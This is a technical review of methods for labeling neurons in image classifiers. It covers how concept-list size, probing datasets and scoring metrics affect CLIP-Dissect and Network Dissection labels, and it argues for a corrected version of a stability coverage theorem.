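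A longer concept list can also improve a label, since it is more likely to contain a suitable word. Oikarinen and Weng measured this on the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used the cosine similarity between CLIP-Dissect's label and the known class name, where 1 means identical wording. All the results below use the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Concept set | Similarity to the class name |
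|---|---|
| Broden | 0.420 |
| 3,000 English words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 English words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 English words | 0.526 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.975 |

The best list is also the shortest, because it contains the right answer for every neuron. The most important factor is whether the list includes a good name for what the neuron responds to. The error limit does not measure this, because it compares the chosen label only with other candidates on the same list.

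The error limit also does not depend on the content of the images. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with the 1,000 class names as candidates and different probing sets. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 95.0 per cent of the neurons with the ImageNet validation images but for only 46.2 per cent with the training images of CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs. Both sets have 50,000 images, so an error limit based on the number of images and concepts would be the same for both. Such a limit describes the error relative to the kind of image the researcher has sampled.

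A longer concept list may still make labels less stable, because it contains more near-synonyms with almost the same score. Yan and colleagues did not compare stability across lists of different lengths.

### Rare concepts

Some scores, including AUROC, stabilise slowly when few images show the concept. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it, and it was about 89 per cent for "cross_walk" on neuron 1. In its formula, n is the number of probing images multiplied by the share that show the concept and by the share that do not. For a rare concept, this is close to the number of images that show it.

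The table gives the error limits for 50,000 probing images, 1,198 concepts and a 5 per cent risk. The IoU limits are for a neuron that is on for 5 per cent of the images.

| Share of images with the concept | Number of images | AUROC | Target activation rate | IoU, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 5,000 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 1 per cent | 500 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.046 |
| 0.1 per cent | 50 | 0.328 | 0.328 | 0.046 |

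An AUROC of 0.5 means no relationship, so an error of 0.328 would make a useless label look nearly as good as the crosswalk label. Many Broden concepts are rare. Bau and colleagues included any concept with at least 10 images, and Broden's scene labels average 38 images each. The limit on the AUROC error is 0.38 with 38 images and 0.73 with 10, and a limit of 0.73 rules out almost nothing.

Dalal and colleagues avoided this problem when they measured target activation rates on Google pictures. They searched for each label separately, so a rare concept had about as many target pictures as a common one.

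IoU seems to work better for rare concepts, but this is partly because its value is so low. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the concept appears in one image in 1,000, and the neuron is on for 5 per cent of all images and for 90 per cent of those with the concept. Out of 100,000 images, 100 show the concept, 5,000 turn the neuron on, and 90 do both. The IoU is 90/5,010, or 0.018. An error limit of 0.046 is too large to distinguish that concept from one with no overlap.

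Accuracy settled fastest in the simulations for both common and rare concepts, but it hardly separates the candidates. In the same example, the concept has an accuracy of 0.9508, while a concept that never appears would score 0.95. The difference of 0.0008 is far smaller than the error limit of 0.010 with 50,000 images. Choosing a score for speed alone would mean choosing accuracy, even though it often barely changes when half of a concept's labels disappear, as the first section described. Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUROC also failed their tests, while IoU passed.

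CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that none of the probing images show. Oikarinen and Weng report that when they probed with CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird neurons. Network Dissection could not do this, because it needs image regions annotated with the concept.

### Checking the coverage theorem

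Yan and colleagues also offer a guarantee for the set of labels. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the "desired" concept, meaning the one with the highest true score. It uses p, the probability that a single run picks some other concept, and k(S), the number of runs that the set S accounts for. In its printed form, with K runs, it is

P(desired concept in S) ≥ sum of C(K, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(K − i), for i from 0 to K − k(S) − 1

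where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K. The right-hand side is the probability of at most K − k(S) − 1 wrong runs.

This cannot be right, because the guarantee weakens as the set grows. If the set covers 95 of 100 runs, the sum goes up to i = 4. If adding another label raises the coverage to 98 runs, the sum stops at i = 1 and the guarantee falls, although the larger set is at least as likely to contain the desired concept. If the set covers all 100 runs, the sum is empty and the guarantee is zero.

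The correct limit follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the desired concept is not in S. Then every run that picked a label in S was wrong, so there were at least k(S) wrong runs.
2. The probability that S misses the desired concept is therefore no greater than the probability of at least k(S) wrong runs.
3. The probability that S contains it is at least the probability of at most k(S) − 1 wrong runs.

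The sum should therefore go up to k(S) − 1 instead of K − k(S) − 1. The set depends on the outcome of the runs, so it is safest to replace k(S) with 95, the threshold chosen in advance.

The error seems to come from the proof in the appendix. One step needs the probability that the desired concept wins at least a certain number of runs, but the formula adds up the probabilities for that number or fewer. The last line also swaps p and 1 − p relative to the theorem in the main text.

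The next table compares the two versions for 100 runs. The guarantees are in per cent.

| Runs covered by the set | Printed, p = 0.01 | Printed, p = 0.1 | Corrected, p = 0.1 | Corrected, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 99.7 | 2.4 | over 99.9 | 94.2 |
| 98 | 73.6 | 0.03 | over 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

The corrected guarantee is much stronger. Even if nine runs in ten are wrong, the desired concept should win about ten of the 100 runs, so a set of concepts that leaves out the winners of at most five runs will probably include it.

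### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The correction fixes the arithmetic, but the calculation still treats the 100 runs as independent, as if each one used a fresh sample of images from the world. All the runs draw their images from one collection, so they share its peculiarities.

Suppose that every redraw returns the desired concept in nine collections out of ten and the same wrong concept in the tenth. A single run is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the set contains the desired concept only 90 per cent of the time, but the corrected formula gives a success rate of over 99.9 per cent. In the tenth collection, all 100 runs would return the same wrong label, so it would look perfectly stable.

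The theorem also requires the desired concept to be in the concept set and to score higher than every other candidate by a clear margin. The size of the margin determines p. For IoU with 500 images that affect the score and 1,198 concepts, p is below 1 only if the margin exceeds 0.18. Most neurons have a best IoU below that, so their margin is too small. On ADE20K, the IoU of neuron 383 from the previous section was 0.005 higher for "bed" than for "curtain". If that were the true margin, the theorem would require more than 600,000 images that affect the score to guarantee anything.

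Two synonyms on the same list also break this assumption, because neither can score much higher than the other. This is harmless, since either word would do. A near tie between "bed" and "curtain" matters more, and redrawing the images can reveal such cases even without a guarantee. If each label scored highest in about half the runs, a reader would know not to rely on either.

The redraws test only whether a label would change with another sample from the same source, though Yan and colleagues present them as a test of whether it would change with a different probing dataset. Redrawing ADE20K images could not have revealed the changes that Ramaswamy and colleagues found when they switched to Pascal, because every redraw has roughly the same mix of subjects.

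*Certified Circuits* (2026) gives a related guarantee that does not rely on fresh samples. It studies circuits, the groups of neurons that a network uses for a particular class, and certifies them against a limited number of changes to the images that define the class. The paper also repeats the certification 40 times with different random seeds on 100 ImageNet classes. The average IoU between the parts of circuits from different runs was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the ten least stable classes. Like the redraws, these repeated runs keep the same source of images, so they test only the randomness in the procedure. The certificate is closer to what a user of a neuron label needs, because it concerns how many images would have to change before the result changed. But it covers whether a neuron belongs to a circuit, not which label the neuron gets.

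Redrawing Broden image by image keeps the proportions of its source collections almost the same in every run. With little extra work, researchers could run a harder test by leaving out one whole collection at a time and relabeling the neurons. For concepts that appear in more than one collection, this would show whether a label depends on where the photographs came from.
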